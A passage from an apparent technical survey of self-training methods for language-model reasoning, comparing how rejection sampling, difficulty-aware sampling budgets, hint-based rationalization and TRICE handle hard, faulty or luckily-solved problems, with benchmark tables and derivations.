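| InternVL2.5-4B, 16 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 51.9 |

Padding raised scores in all four settings, by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Capping raised them by about a point in three settings and lowered them by 1.7 points in the fourth. Padding helped most on test problems from the same source as the training data, where scores rose by 2.5 to 4.9 points. On the other two benchmarks, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 2.3. For comparison, ordinary self-training with eight attempts had raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average by about ten points.

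Even this comparison is confounded by training length. Guo and colleagues train for one epoch per round, so padding lengthens training and capping shortens it. Some of padding's advantage may come from the extra steps.

They also deleted every problem that Qwen2-VL-7B had solved in all 16 attempts. The average barely changed, from 41.4 to 41.3, and the score on problems from the training source fell by 1.3 points. Removing these mastered problems should have helped if training on them did much harm, so the result fits the gradient analysis.

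Developers can also overcorrect for this bias. Xue and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, varied the proportion of hard problems, and found that a balanced mix worked better than one with more hard problems. They suggest that too many hard problems can weaken the model's existing ability to solve easy ones.

I estimate that the imbalance itself lowers scores by a point or two in these experiments, which all used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

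### Faulty problems among the never-solved

A model can fail a problem for reasons other than difficulty. The answer key may be wrong, or the question may omit information needed to answer it. The checking program may reject a correct answer, or the attempt may reach its length limit before producing one. Such problems collect among the never-solved because the filter rejects attempts at them even when the reasoning is good.

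*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) describes seven ways that checkers for mathematics go wrong. If the solution is "5 or 13", a checker may read only one value. It may treat 5, 3, 4 as different from 3, 4, 5 when the order does not matter, or record a model's first answer of 20 even though the model later corrected it to 25.

To screen out wrong answer keys, Mayilvahanan and colleagues took problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 16 times and gave them to two stronger models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini. They kept a problem only if at least one of them reproduced the listed answer within two attempts, which also removed sound problems that were too hard for both. After the screening, there were still 41 problems that none of the eleven base models in the study solved, with 1,024 attempts per model, so some never-solved problems are hard and have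 answers that a stronger model has confirmed.

Checker errors occur even on AIME, where every answer is a whole number. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a manual review of responses to 90 AIME problems, drawn from a pool of 256 responses per problem. The reviewers found valid solutions that the automatic checker had missed. They also found three responses with invalid derivations but correct final answers.

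Length limits can also cut off attempts that would have reached a correct answer. Qu and colleagues warn that this makes easy problems look hard, so they allowed up to 32,000 tokens when selecting hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a limit of 3,072 tokens, which cut off 4.3% of Qwen3-1.7B's attempts at MATH test problems and 37% of its attempts at the 2024 AIME. After reinforcement learning with the answer key, the model wrote longer responses, and the AIME figure rose to 64%. Not all of these attempts would have succeeded with more tokens, but a limit that suits the initial model may be too low after training.

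Zhang and colleagues measured how many never-solved tasks are faulty in SWE-Gym, a collection drawn from real projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. In each task, the model reads a report of a bug or a requested change, and hidden tests check its fix. The usual check on such collections confirms only that the original code fails the tests and the original developers' fix passes them, so a test can still require something that isn't in the report. In one task, the report includes a request for a warning about an outdated feature but doesn't give any wording, while the test requires the developers' exact sentence.

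For the audit, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol compared every check in the relevant tests with the report. When either model flagged a check, both wrote alternative fixes that followed the report but differed in the disputed detail. A task counted as faulty if its tests rejected a reasonable alternative and the researchers could not repair the report. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that Qwen3.5-9B never solved in eight attempts were faulty, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human labels from another project showed a similar contrast, 61% against 21%. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 flagged checks without seeing the verdicts and agreed that 33 required something that neither the report nor the code specified.

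Zhang and colleagues separated the faulty tasks further by giving the model 16 more attempts at the never-solved tasks, with a larger budget. Of the tasks that remained unsolved, 79.2% were faulty, compared with 34.4% of those the model now solved at least once. When the researchers could repair a report by adding the missing requirement, the model succeeded an average of 2.1 more times out of eight, and one task went from zero successes to seven.

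Of the never-solved tasks in the full pool of 1,413, 71.3% were faulty, so only about 15% of the pool was both never solved and free of a detected fault. These rates should not be applied to mathematics, where a question usually specifies its answer more completely than a bug report specifies a fix.

In plain self-training, a faulty task that the model never solves wastes attempts but adds no bad examples. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit in GRPO from replacing never-solved tasks with ones the model sometimes solved. The average gain over the base model was 0.9 points after the replacement, compared with 1.4 for the original tasks. Training on audited tasks gained 3.9 points. A filter on pass rates keeps faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves, and these do affect training.

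Training on a solution to every never-solved problem is riskier. If developers add the reference solution for a faulty task to the training data, they train the model to supply details that nobody asked for. If they sample until an attempt passes, they may select one that passes the test for the wrong reason. In one SWE-Gym task, 30 of 40 training attempts did what the issue report asked and earned no reward, while the only attempt that passed did more than the report asked.

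## Sampling hard problems more often

Developers can sample more attempts at problems the model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one correct solution, so hard problems can take a lot of compute. Published methods differ in how they measure difficulty, how many extra attempts they give a hard problem, and when they stop sampling.

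### How DART divides up the attempts

The best-known method is difficulty-aware rejection tuning (DART), from Tong and colleagues. It first estimates each problem's difficulty as its fail rate, the fraction of attempts that are wrong. The correct attempts from this stage can go straight into the training data.

DART then sets a target number of correct attempts for each problem. The Uniform version sets the target at 40 for every problem. The Prop2Diff version makes the target proportional to the fail rate, with a target of 192 for the hardest problems, so a problem that the model fails a quarter of the time would have a target of about 48. DART samples each problem until it reaches the target or a cap on attempts, and if it hits the cap first, it keeps whatever correct attempts it has. Prop2Diff also guarantees every easy problem at least one example where possible, because an easy problem's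 target could otherwise round down to zero.

Tong and colleagues applied both versions to the roughly 15,000 training problems of GSM8K and MATH. Each version produced about 590,000 examples, to which they added the original human-written solutions. Prop2Diff produced an average of 8.5 examples per GSM8K problem, 14 per level 1 MATH problem and 107 per level 5 problem. Both versions produced at least one correct solution for 99.1% of the level 5 problems, compared with 62.9% for ordinary rejection sampling.

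A separate model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, made all the attempts, and its failures also determined which problems counted as hard. DART as published is therefore a single round of distillation. It shows how a different mix of problems affects a student model, but gives only indirect evidence of what would happen if a model sampled its own hard problems more often.

### Results at equal data size

For comparison, Tong and colleagues used the same model to generate a dataset of the same size by ordinary rejection sampling. They then trained four base models on each dataset and averaged the scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

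| Student model | Ordinary rejection sampling | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two weaker models gained 3 to 4.5 points. On MATH alone, Prop2Diff raised their scores by almost 7 points. The two stronger models gained about one point on average. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, Prop2Diff lowered the scores of all four models by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

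The datasets are the same size, so a difference in training length cannot explain these gains, though it might explain the results of the padding experiment by Guo and colleagues. But DART's data contain both a larger share of hard problems and more varied solutions to each one, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

Tong and colleagues suspect that DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama3-70B gained less because pre-training had already covered most of what they could learn from these 15,000 problems. When the researchers varied the amount of data from a few thousand examples to nearly a million, DeepSeekMath-7B passed 50% on MATH with only thousands of examples and then gained about three more points. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gained over 20 points across the same range.

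Of the student models, DeepSeekMath-7B has the setup closest to self-training, because the model that generated its training solutions is the same base model after reinforcement learning. With Prop2Diff, DeepSeekMath-7B reached an average score of 49.4, compared with 49.3 for the model that generated the solutions.

In an ablation that removed the guarantee of one example for every easy problem, Prop2Diff lost about 8 points on GSM8K when the dataset was small, and the loss shrank as the dataset grew. Adding one correct solution to each problem that ordinary rejection sampling had missed brought no significant improvement on MATH. Ordinary sampling had missed about 15% of the MATH problems, or roughly 1,100, so these additions would make up only 0.2% of a dataset of 590,000 examples. Covering a hard problem once therefore helps much less than giving it dozens of solutions.

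### The sampling bill

DART needs many attempts to build its datasets. With a cap of 2,048 attempts per problem, Uniform reached its target on over 90% of the problems. This took about 5 million attempts in total, or between eight and nine for every example kept. Prop2Diff needed a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million attempts to reach its target on the same share of problems. The model that generates the solutions averages about 70% on the GSM8K and MATH tests, so ordinary rejection sampling would need only about a million attempts for a dataset of this size.

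Tong and colleagues brought more than 95% of the problems to their target. This took about 150 million attempts and 160 days of computing on one A100 GPU. They suggest that stopping at 85% or 90% might have worked nearly as well with much less computing.

DART also points out that the sampling has to be done only once, because anyone can train on the finished dataset. This does not apply to self-training, where the model changes after every round and the developers have to sample again. The compute required also depends on the length of the attempts. DART limited them to 2,048 tokens, and current reasoning models often write many times that.

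### Extra attempts within the self-training loop

DAST, from Xue and colleagues, has the model write its own training data and re-estimates problem difficulty in each round. It sorts problems by measured pass rate and multiplies the number of attempts for those with lower rates.

| Measured pass rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 3 |
| Above 0 but under 0.4 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 |

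With five times as many attempts, a problem with p = 0.2 yields as many correct solutions as one the model always solves. At p = 0.05 it yields a quarter as many, and at p = 0.01 a twentieth. DAST therefore evens out the number of correct solutions among problems with higher p but leaves those for the hardest problems scarce, though the amount of sampling it needs stays predictable.

DAST also controls solution length. Its prompt includes worked examples from the same level of difficulty that are longer than average for that level, so the model writes longer solutions to harder problems. Matching the examples to the problem's level gave an average of 41.9% on test problems from the training sources, compared with 35.6% to 38.9% when all the examples came from any one level. The extra attempts helped more than the length control. Llama-3.1-8B did better with the full method than with ordinary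 rejection sampling over several rounds, using a similar amount of data and the same number of training steps. It also did better than with DART, though Xue and colleagues ran DART on a small scale, with 4 correct attempts per problem in its Uniform version instead of 40.

Another approach retries only the problems the model has not yet solved, so it doesn't need to estimate difficulty. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, give every problem 2 attempts. Problems without a correct attempt get 10 more, and those that still have none get another 100. An easy problem takes little more than 2 attempts on average, and a never-solved one takes 112.

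This schedule balances the data fairly well except on the hardest problems. On average, a problem yields 1.9 correct attempts at p = 0.9, 3.1 at p = 0.2, 3.3 at p = 0.05, and 1.0 at p = 0.01, but only 0.1 at p = 0.001.

The measured benefit was small. Liu and colleagues applied the schedule to 5,000 problems, using a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had already trained to check and revise its answers. They fine-tuned the original model on the resulting attempts, and its average over seven benchmarks went from 67.2 to 67.1. Its score rose from 90.6 to 95.1 on TabMWP, which has problems about tables, but fell from 50.0 to 42.5 on AMC23, which has competition problems. Combining these attempts with the data on checking and revising raised some scores and lowered others. The experiments varied the mix of data but kept the sampling schedule fixed, so they do not show whether escalation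 works better than dividing the same number of attempts evenly among problems.

### The case for problems of middling difficulty

Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion in *HS-STAR* that seems to contradict DART. They had Qwen2.5-3B attempt each problem 100 times, then classed problems as easy if the model solved them more than 87.5% of the time, hard if it solved them less than 12.5% of the time, and "boundary" if they fell in between.

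With eight attempts per problem, training on boundary problems alone worked better than training on all problems by 0.2 points. Training only on easy or only on hard problems worked much worse. The researchers then gave the whole sampling budget to one group at a time, so each problem in that group received more attempts. Training on the boundary group again worked best.

HS-STaR applies this without needing 100 attempts per problem. The model makes three attempts at each problem, then uses the remaining budget, about five per problem, on the boundary problems. Three attempts are weak evidence, since the model fails all three about a third of the time on a problem with p = 0.3, so the method also uses a process reward model to score individual reasoning steps. A problem counts as hard only if all three attempts fail and their reasoning scores poorly. If the reasoning looks promising, the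 problem stays in the boundary group.

The clearest test used Qwen2.5-7B and varied only which problems received the remaining attempts. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks after three rounds.

| Where the remaining attempts went | Average score |
|---|---|
| All problems equally | 45.7 |
| Easy problems only | 44.2 |
| Hard problems only | 42.2 |
| Boundary and hard problems | 46.0 |
| Boundary and easy problems | 47.2 |
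| Boundary problems only | 47.5 |

Concentrating on hard problems was the worst choice, 3.5 points below an even split. Estimating difficulty accurately, from 100 attempts instead of three, raised the best result only to 47.9, so poor difficulty estimates were not the main limit.

### Can both findings be right?

Most of the disagreement arises because the two papers hold different quantities fixed. Tong and colleagues fix the number of training examples and make as many attempts as they need to fill the quotas, whereas Xiong and colleagues fix the number of attempts. A correct solution to a hard problem may well be more useful for training than one to an easy problem, yet still be a poor use of limited attempts if it takes fifty to find and the easy one takes one.

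The training method further reduces the benefit of extra samples on hard problems. HS-STaR uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of attempts and makes the correct attempt in each pair more probable relative to the incorrect one. Each problem supplies as many pairs as it has correct or incorrect attempts, whichever is fewer. With eight attempts, a problem with success rate p = 0.5 supplies 2.9 pairs on average, and one with p = 0.05 supplies 0.4. A problem with p = 0.95 also supplies only 0.4, because incorrect attempts are scarce. Problems of medium difficulty would therefore look best under this rule even if every pair were equally useful for training.

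The two papers also use "hard" for different problems. DART sets its target number of examples in proportion to the fail rate. Level 5 problems averaged 107 examples out of a maximum of 192, which implies that the model that wrote DART's solutions failed those problems somewhat more than half the time. On average, then, DART's hardest official level falls within the range that HS-STaR calls "boundary". The model that wrote the solutions was also much better at mathematics than the two students that gained most. It scored 53.1% on MATH, while Llama3-8B scored 21.2% before training. Many of the solutions were therefore ones that the student could seldom have produced itself.

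Problem quality may matter too. HS-STaR used a filtered subset of NuminaMath-1.5, which contains about 900,000 problems. Any faulty problems left among the hard ones would make the hard group seem less valuable than it is.

Results conflict on whether harder problems should get more examples. Prop2Diff gave more examples to problems near the bottom of the range and beat Uniform on average for all four students. Xue and colleagues, with a model that wrote its own data, found that a balanced mix beat a harder one. Neither the DART nor the HS-STaR experiments settle this. A test that could settle it would fine-tune a model on equal numbers of its own correct attempts from boundary and from hard problems. Until someone runs that test, the evidence for self-training favors middling problems when attempts are scarce, and it does not establish that the hardest problems should get the most examples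 even when attempts are plentiful.

### Budgets that make the gradient less noisy

Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, divide the sampling budget among problems to minimize noise in the gradient estimate. Their method, GVM-RAFT, averages the gradient over the correct attempts at each problem. This average is noisy when there are few correct attempts, so the method allocates more samples to problems where they would reduce the noise most.

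Let n_i be the number of attempts at problem i, p_i its pass rate, and G_i the typical length of the gradient from one correct attempt. About n_i p_i attempts succeed, and the variance of an average shrinks in proportion to the number of terms. The total variance is therefore at most

Σ G_i² / (n_i p_i), summed over problems.

For a fixed total number of attempts, this sum is smallest when n_i is proportional to G_i / √p_i. If the gradients are equally long, a problem with p = 0.05 should get about 4.2 times as many attempts as one with p = 0.9. The harder problem would need 18 times as many attempts as the easier one to yield the same number of correct attempts, as DART's Uniform requires, so GVM-RAFT still collects fewer correct attempts from the harder problem.

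The formula has a flaw at the bottom of the range, where the recommended budget grows without limit. Yao and colleagues note that some problems are out of the model's reach or have a wrong answer key, so they add a penalty. The budget becomes proportional to

G_i / √(p_i + α / p_i^(β−1)),

where α and β are settings that the developers choose, with β at least 2. As p_i approaches zero, the new term grows and the budget falls to zero. Take β = 2 and, for illustration, α = 0.0025. The budget then peaks at p = 0.05, with three times as many attempts as at p = 0.9. At p = 0.001 it is only 0.6 times as large as at p = 0.9, whereas the formula without the penalty would make it 30 times as large.

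To apply the formula, developers first have the model attempt each problem a few times, such as 8 or 32, and use the results to estimate p_i and G_i. If every attempt fails, there is no gradient to measure, and the formula gives no reason to assign the problem more attempts. Yao and colleagues found that a larger first batch shifted the budget toward harder problems, probably because more of them had at least one success.

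GVM-RAFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on five benchmarks to 39.6, from 36.4 for the same training with a sampling budget split evenly across problems. The 7-billion-parameter version's average barely changed, from 49.06 to 49.13. The smaller model trained two to four times as fast in update steps, but that count leaves out the attempts spent on estimation. Using the allocation rule with GRPO also raised the smaller model's average, from 38.1 to 40.4.

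DART gives hard problems more attempts so that they have more influence on training. GVM-RAFT also gives them more attempts, but it averages over each problem's correct attempts, so the extra attempts mainly make a hard problem's contribution more reliable.

### Why more attempts can mean worse reasoning

All of these budgets count lucky attempts as successes, which becomes a serious weakness for hard problems.

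Let s be the probability that an attempt reaches the correct answer through sound reasoning, and g the probability that it reaches it by luck. The pass rate is s + g, and the fraction of attempts passing the filter that use sound reasoning is s / (s + g). Suppose g is 0.01 for every problem. The last column of the table assumes a quota of 40 correct attempts per problem, as in DART's Uniform strategy.

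| Probability of a sound solution, s | Pass rate | Sound share of kept attempts | Lucky attempts among 40 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 98% | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 91% | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 50% | 20 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 9% | 36 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0% | 40 |

More sampling does not change the sound share for any one problem, because sound and lucky attempts increase together. But sampling hard problems more often means more of the data comes from problems with a low sound share. Easy-problem bias had been keeping most of that unsound reasoning out. With 16 attempts at each problem, each supplies 0.16 lucky attempts on average, and 7.6% of the kept attempts across the five problems are lucky. The figure rises to 50% with a quota of 40 kept attempts per problem, and to 57% with targets proportional to the fail rate, as in Prop2Diff.

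The value of g depends strongly on the form of the answer. On true-or-false questions, a model might reason soundly with probability s and otherwise guess at random. The fraction of correct answers that come from sound reasoning is then 2s / (1 + s), which is a third at s = 0.2. When the answer is a long algebraic expression, g may be far below 0.01, and the same quota would do much less harm.

Checking the reasoning as well as the answer filters out lucky attempts directly. If a checker rejects nine in ten lucky attempts and no sound ones, the sound share at s = 0.001 rises from 9% to 50%. HS-STaR does something similar when it ranks the correct attempts by their process reward and trains on the highest-ranked ones. GVM-RAFT's penalty also helps, but more crudely, by taking attempts away from problems with very low pass rates.

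### Evidence from training

Zelikman and colleagues met this problem in the original STaR experiments. To solve more of the training problems without showing the model the answers, they tried sampling more attempts at a higher temperature, which makes the model choose less probable tokens more often. At temperatures such as 0.5 and 0.7, the resulting models were consistently worse than those from the basic loop. The researchers saw many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning. In the addition task, the written steps became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

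Tong and colleagues got good results sampling at a temperature of 1.6, and the difference between the models that wrote the solutions probably explains much of this. GPT-J initially added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, so sound attempts were rare, whereas DeepSeekMath-7B-RL could solve about half of the MATH test problems. But Tong and colleagues did not check the reasoning in their data, and their benchmarks score only final answers, so some of the 192 solutions to the hardest problems may be unsound without the results showing it.

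In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of guessing using PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles that ask whether a statement is true or false. LLaMA 13B attempted 200 puzzles in each of two rounds. Ordinary self-training did not meaningfully improve the model because so many of its correct answers were guesses.

The researchers then gave the model a tool that restricts marked reasoning steps to valid deductions. Training on all correct answers produced with the tool raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, but the model still sometimes made a few valid deductions and then guessed. Training only on answers that the deductions proved raised accuracy to as much as 86%. Both runs used the tool and differed in the filter, so comparing them gives the best evidence that removing lucky attempts helps. True-or-false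 puzzles are an extreme case, though, so the result doesn't show how large the effect would be in mathematics with open answers.

*AdaSTaR* (2025) found that steering STaR toward harder problems raised the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning and made the rationales worse. The method therefore holds back hard problems while the model is still weak.

### Unsound reasoning in newer models

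Stronger models still produce lucky attempts. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found correct answers that rested on skipped steps, unjustified assumptions, miscalculations and misread definitions. For one AIME problem, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave the right answer without any intermediate calculation. On AIME, correct answers with flawed solutions were much more common among general models than among models specialized in mathematics. This fits the arithmetic above, since when a model finds fewer sound solutions, a larger share of its correct answers should be lucky.

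*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined a version of Qwen3-4B trained on final answers alone. Some attempts contained what the paper calls a miracle step, where a confused derivation jumps to the correct result without justification. One attempt went through several unfocused steps and then stated that x = 1003. Other attempts contained errors that didn't change the final answer. For example, a model that finds x = −5 instead of 5 still gets full credit if the question asks for the absolute value.

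Counts of flawed rationales can overstate the danger of training on them, because a rationale with a mistake may still contain a valid argument for its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 attempts that had a correct final answer and an error somewhere in the reasoning. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. In both, the part that the model got right by luck had few possible values, since one required deciding whether a quantity went up or down and the other asked for a small count. Many of the errors in the other attempts did not affect the conclusion, for instance because the model later corrected them. The sample is small, however, and a rare success on a nearly impossible problem may be worse than a typical correct answer.

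A model can also reach a correct answer without relying on its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzles, rewarding only the final answer. To measure whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the text off at successive points and checked how much the probability of its final answer changed. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning mattered less after training. They also removed the answer from the text and asked another model whether the reasoning alone pointed to it. On 17 tasks, the reasoning pointed to the answer less often after training.

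On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. Accuracy had improved through training, so the correct answers were not lucky guesses, but the rationales did not explain them either. These results come from reinforcement learning, and the figures may not hold for rejection sampling, but its filter also fails to detect when a rationale does not explain the answer. If a model can often answer a problem correctly without working it out in writing, g can be large even where random guessing would almost never succeed.

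### What no budget can repair

Even after about 150 million attempts, about 30 of the 7,500 MATH training problems (0.4%) had no solution marked correct in DART's data. The number of attempts doesn't show whether these problems were too hard for the model generating the solutions or had faulty answer keys.

Other problems have a nonzero pass rate that is too low to be useful. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL generated about 35,000 attempts per hour on one A100 processor. For a problem with p = 0.000001, one correct attempt would take about 29 hours on average, and a quota of 40 would take about 48 days. Filling that quota for a thousand such problems would take over 130 years on one processor, and each round of self-training would take a similar amount of time until the pass rates rose.

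When s is zero and g is not, sampling more attempts does harm, because every attempt that passes the filter is unsound. The pass rate doesn't reveal this, since a rate of 1% could come from sound solutions or from unsound ones that passed by accident.

A larger budget also can't add new problems to the training set, which may have been what DART's two strongest student models needed. Whatever the budget, sampling from the question alone only selects among solutions the model could already write. The developers know the correct answer to each problem, but they use it only to filter solutions the model has already written.

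## Showing the model the answer and asking for the reasoning

Rationalization puts the known answer in the prompt so that a model can produce training examples for problems it fails, without a stronger model or thousands of attempts. Later methods show the model a hint or a full solution instead. In all of these methods, reasoning that is easy to write when the answer is given may be of little use for solving problems without it.

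### The steps of rationalization

In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues add three steps to each round, between the ordinary attempts and the fine-tuning:

1. The same model attempts every problem again, with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint.
2. Where the ordinary attempt failed, a program keeps the hinted attempt if it ends in the correct answer.
3. The program stores each hinted attempt with the plain question, leaving the hint out.

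The developers then fine-tune on the ordinary and the hinted attempts together.

One worked example in the hinted prompt is a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with five options and "grocery cart" marked as correct. According to the rationale below it, the answer should be a place where grocery items go before checkout, and a grocery cart makes the most sense. For addition problems, the prompt includes the sum before the model writes out its working.

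Step 3 removes the hint because nobody will mark the right option when the model is in use. If the hint stayed in the training examples, the model would learn to reason from a marked option. Without the hint, fine-tuning raises the probability of the rationale given the question alone, as though the model had generated it without help.

### Why the benefit varied

| Benchmark | Without rationalization | With rationalization | Training problems covered only through rationalization |
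|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 72.5% | 8.5% |
| GSM8K | 10.1% | 10.7% | 0.5% |

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, the gain is about 45 of 1,221 test questions. The share of training questions that the model solved without a hint also rose, from 69.7% to 78.2%, so training on hinted rationales also helped when the model had no hint. The gain on GSM8K, about eight of 1,319 test problems, is too small to credit to rationalization, especially since the run that used it had ten more rounds.

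Rationalization had its largest effect on addition. GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with rationalization, and the model could learn sums of several lengths at once. However, this version also trained for longer in its first round. Zelikman and colleagues gave it 300 steps, which would have made the version without rationalization overfit one-digit sums.

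Differences in coverage may explain why the benefit varied. In the final round on CommonsenseQA, GPT-J failed 21.8% of the training questions unaided and reached the answer with a hint on about two fifths of those. On GSM8K, it failed nearly 72% unaided, and the hint rescued fewer than one in a hundred of those. When the correct option is marked, it is easy to justify, though the justification may be poor. The final number of a word problem gives little indication of the two to eight calculations that lead to it, and GPT-J could seldom find them. On addition problems, the sum supplies the digits that the working has to produce, and the working that fits the sum is the same working the model needs when it cannot see the sum.

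A current model could rationalize far more of GSM8K than GPT-J did, but reaching the right answer more often with the hint would not show that its rationales are good training data.

### Weighting a hinted rationale

As derived earlier, the gradient of log p is the average gradient over the model's correct attempts. The ideal training examples are therefore rationales sampled in proportion to how often the model writes them when it succeeds. This distribution is the posterior of the rationale z given the question x and the answer y. Prompting the model with the question alone and keeping the correct attempts gives samples from the posterior, but each success takes 1/p attempts on average.

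The hinted prompt defines a different distribution, q, in which correct attempts are much more common. Zelikman and colleagues describe it as a proposal distribution, meaning one that is easy to sample from and stands in for the one that is wanted. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each correct attempt by

π(z | x) / q(z | x, y),

its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. Wrong attempts get zero, and the weights for one problem are then rescaled to add up to 1.

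Take the pencil problem again, with a weaker model that rarely solves it. Suppose the hinted model writes one of two correct-looking rationales. (Real attempts have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.)

| Rationale | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Weight before rescaling | Share of kept attempts | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six packs at $4 each cost $24 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.067 | 33% | 99% |
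| 18 plus 6 is 24 | 0.0002 | 0.6 | 0.0003 | 67% | 1% |

Putting the answer in the prompt makes the meaningless sum 3,000 times as likely, but the sound calculation only 15 times as likely. Importance weighting cancels this difference, but STaR doesn't use it and trains on every hinted rationale that reaches the answer. STaR also takes the most probable token at each step, so in this example it would probably write only the meaningless sum.

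This correction can work even on a never-solved problem because of the rescaling. If both probabilities without the hint were a million times smaller, the last column would not change, and the problem would still get its full weight in training.

The weights work poorly on long texts. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) tried a method that trains the model and a hinted guide together on weighted rationales, but the rationales sometimes shrank until they were empty. Most tokens are a little less probable without the answer in view, so the ratio falls as the rationale gets longer. At an average of 0.98 per token, a rationale of 100 tokens gets a weight of 0.13 and one of 300 tokens gets 0.002, so the shorter one gets more weight almost regardless of its content.

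Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the guide learned to write whatever the model would have written without the answer and paste in the correct answer at the end, instead of reasoning toward it. Phan and colleagues measured the difference between the guide's distribution and the model's in nats, a unit of information. In one run, it was about 0.61 nats for all the reasoning before the final answer and 42.5 nats for the answer.

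### TRICE

TRICE, the method Phan and colleagues settled on, uses the hint only at the start, to fill a memory with one sampled rationale per training problem. At every training step, the current model attempts each problem in a batch once, without a hint. If the new attempt is correct, it replaces the rationale in memory; otherwise the old one stays. The model then trains on the rationales in memory that lead to the correct answer.

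This rule follows from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that one cannot draw from directly. When the proposals come from the model itself, the probability of accepting a new rationale is the smaller of 1 and

P(correct answer | new rationale) / P(correct answer | old rationale).

A rationale here either ends in the correct answer or doesn't, so both quantities are 0 or 1. A correct proposal is always accepted, and a wrong one never replaces a correct rationale. Each solved problem contributes one rationale regardless of difficulty, which gives the weighting for log p.

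TRICE also uses the new attempts in a control variate, a correction that reduces noise without changing the average. It subtracts β times the gradient of each new attempt, where β is the chance that a new attempt is correct, estimated from the other problems in the batch. At β = 0.9, a correct new attempt gets a weight of 0.1. If the new attempt is wrong, it gets a weight of −0.9, which makes it less likely, and the stored rationale keeps its full weight. The noise goes to zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy on the training set.

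Phan and colleagues tested TRICE with PaLM 2-M on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks with about 150 training examples each. They trained only a short series of vectors placed in front of the prompt and did not change the model's weights.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | GSM8K training problems with a correct rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% | 80.2% |
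| Rejection sampling, four attempts | 64.6% | 77.9% | not reported |
| TRICE without the control variate | 67.8% | 72.8% | 98.9% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% | 98.8% |

TRICE beat STaR by a wide margin on both, probably mainly because STaR trains many times on one fixed set of rationales. On 19 of the 27 tasks, STaR had memorized them almost word for word, so greedy decoding returned the same texts in the next round. This supports sampling fresh attempts but is little evidence for or against hints. On GSM8K, rejection sampling without hints scored higher than TRICE at the same compute per step, although Phan and colleagues list it among the methods that TRICE outperforms. TRICE reached 77.7%, about level with rejection sampling, when it started from rationales in the training set instead of self-generated ones.

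TRICE still omits some problems. If the initial hinted attempt and every later attempt at a problem were wrong, the acceptance formula becomes 0/0 and the memory holds no usable rationale. Phan and colleagues leave such problems out of the gradient because a rationale with a wrong answer cannot come from the posterior. On GSM8K, this happened to about 90 of the 7,473 training problems.

The rule also replaces hinted rationales most slowly on the hardest problems, where they matter most. A stored rationale lasts 1/p visits on average. At p = 0.5, the model replaces it with one of its own after about two visits, but at p = 0.001 it keeps training on the hinted one for about a thousand. The hinted rationale gets full weight throughout, however unlikely the model was to write it without the hint.

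### Training the hinted sampler

Recent methods return to importance weights and try to make them usable. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the starting point is a lower bound:

log P(correct | x) ≥ E[log P(correct | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ π(z | x)),

where E is the average over reasoning z sampled from the hinted distribution q. The first term favors reasoning that leads to the right answer. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from what the model would write from the question alone. The two sides are equal exactly when q is the posterior.

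Zhou and colleagues therefore train a second copy of the model to be a better q. Given the answer in its prompt, this copy learns to write attempts that were made without the hint, weighted by how often they lead to a correct answer. This discourages justifications that the model would never produce unaided. However, never-solved problems supply no training examples, so the hinted copy has to generalize to them from solved problems.

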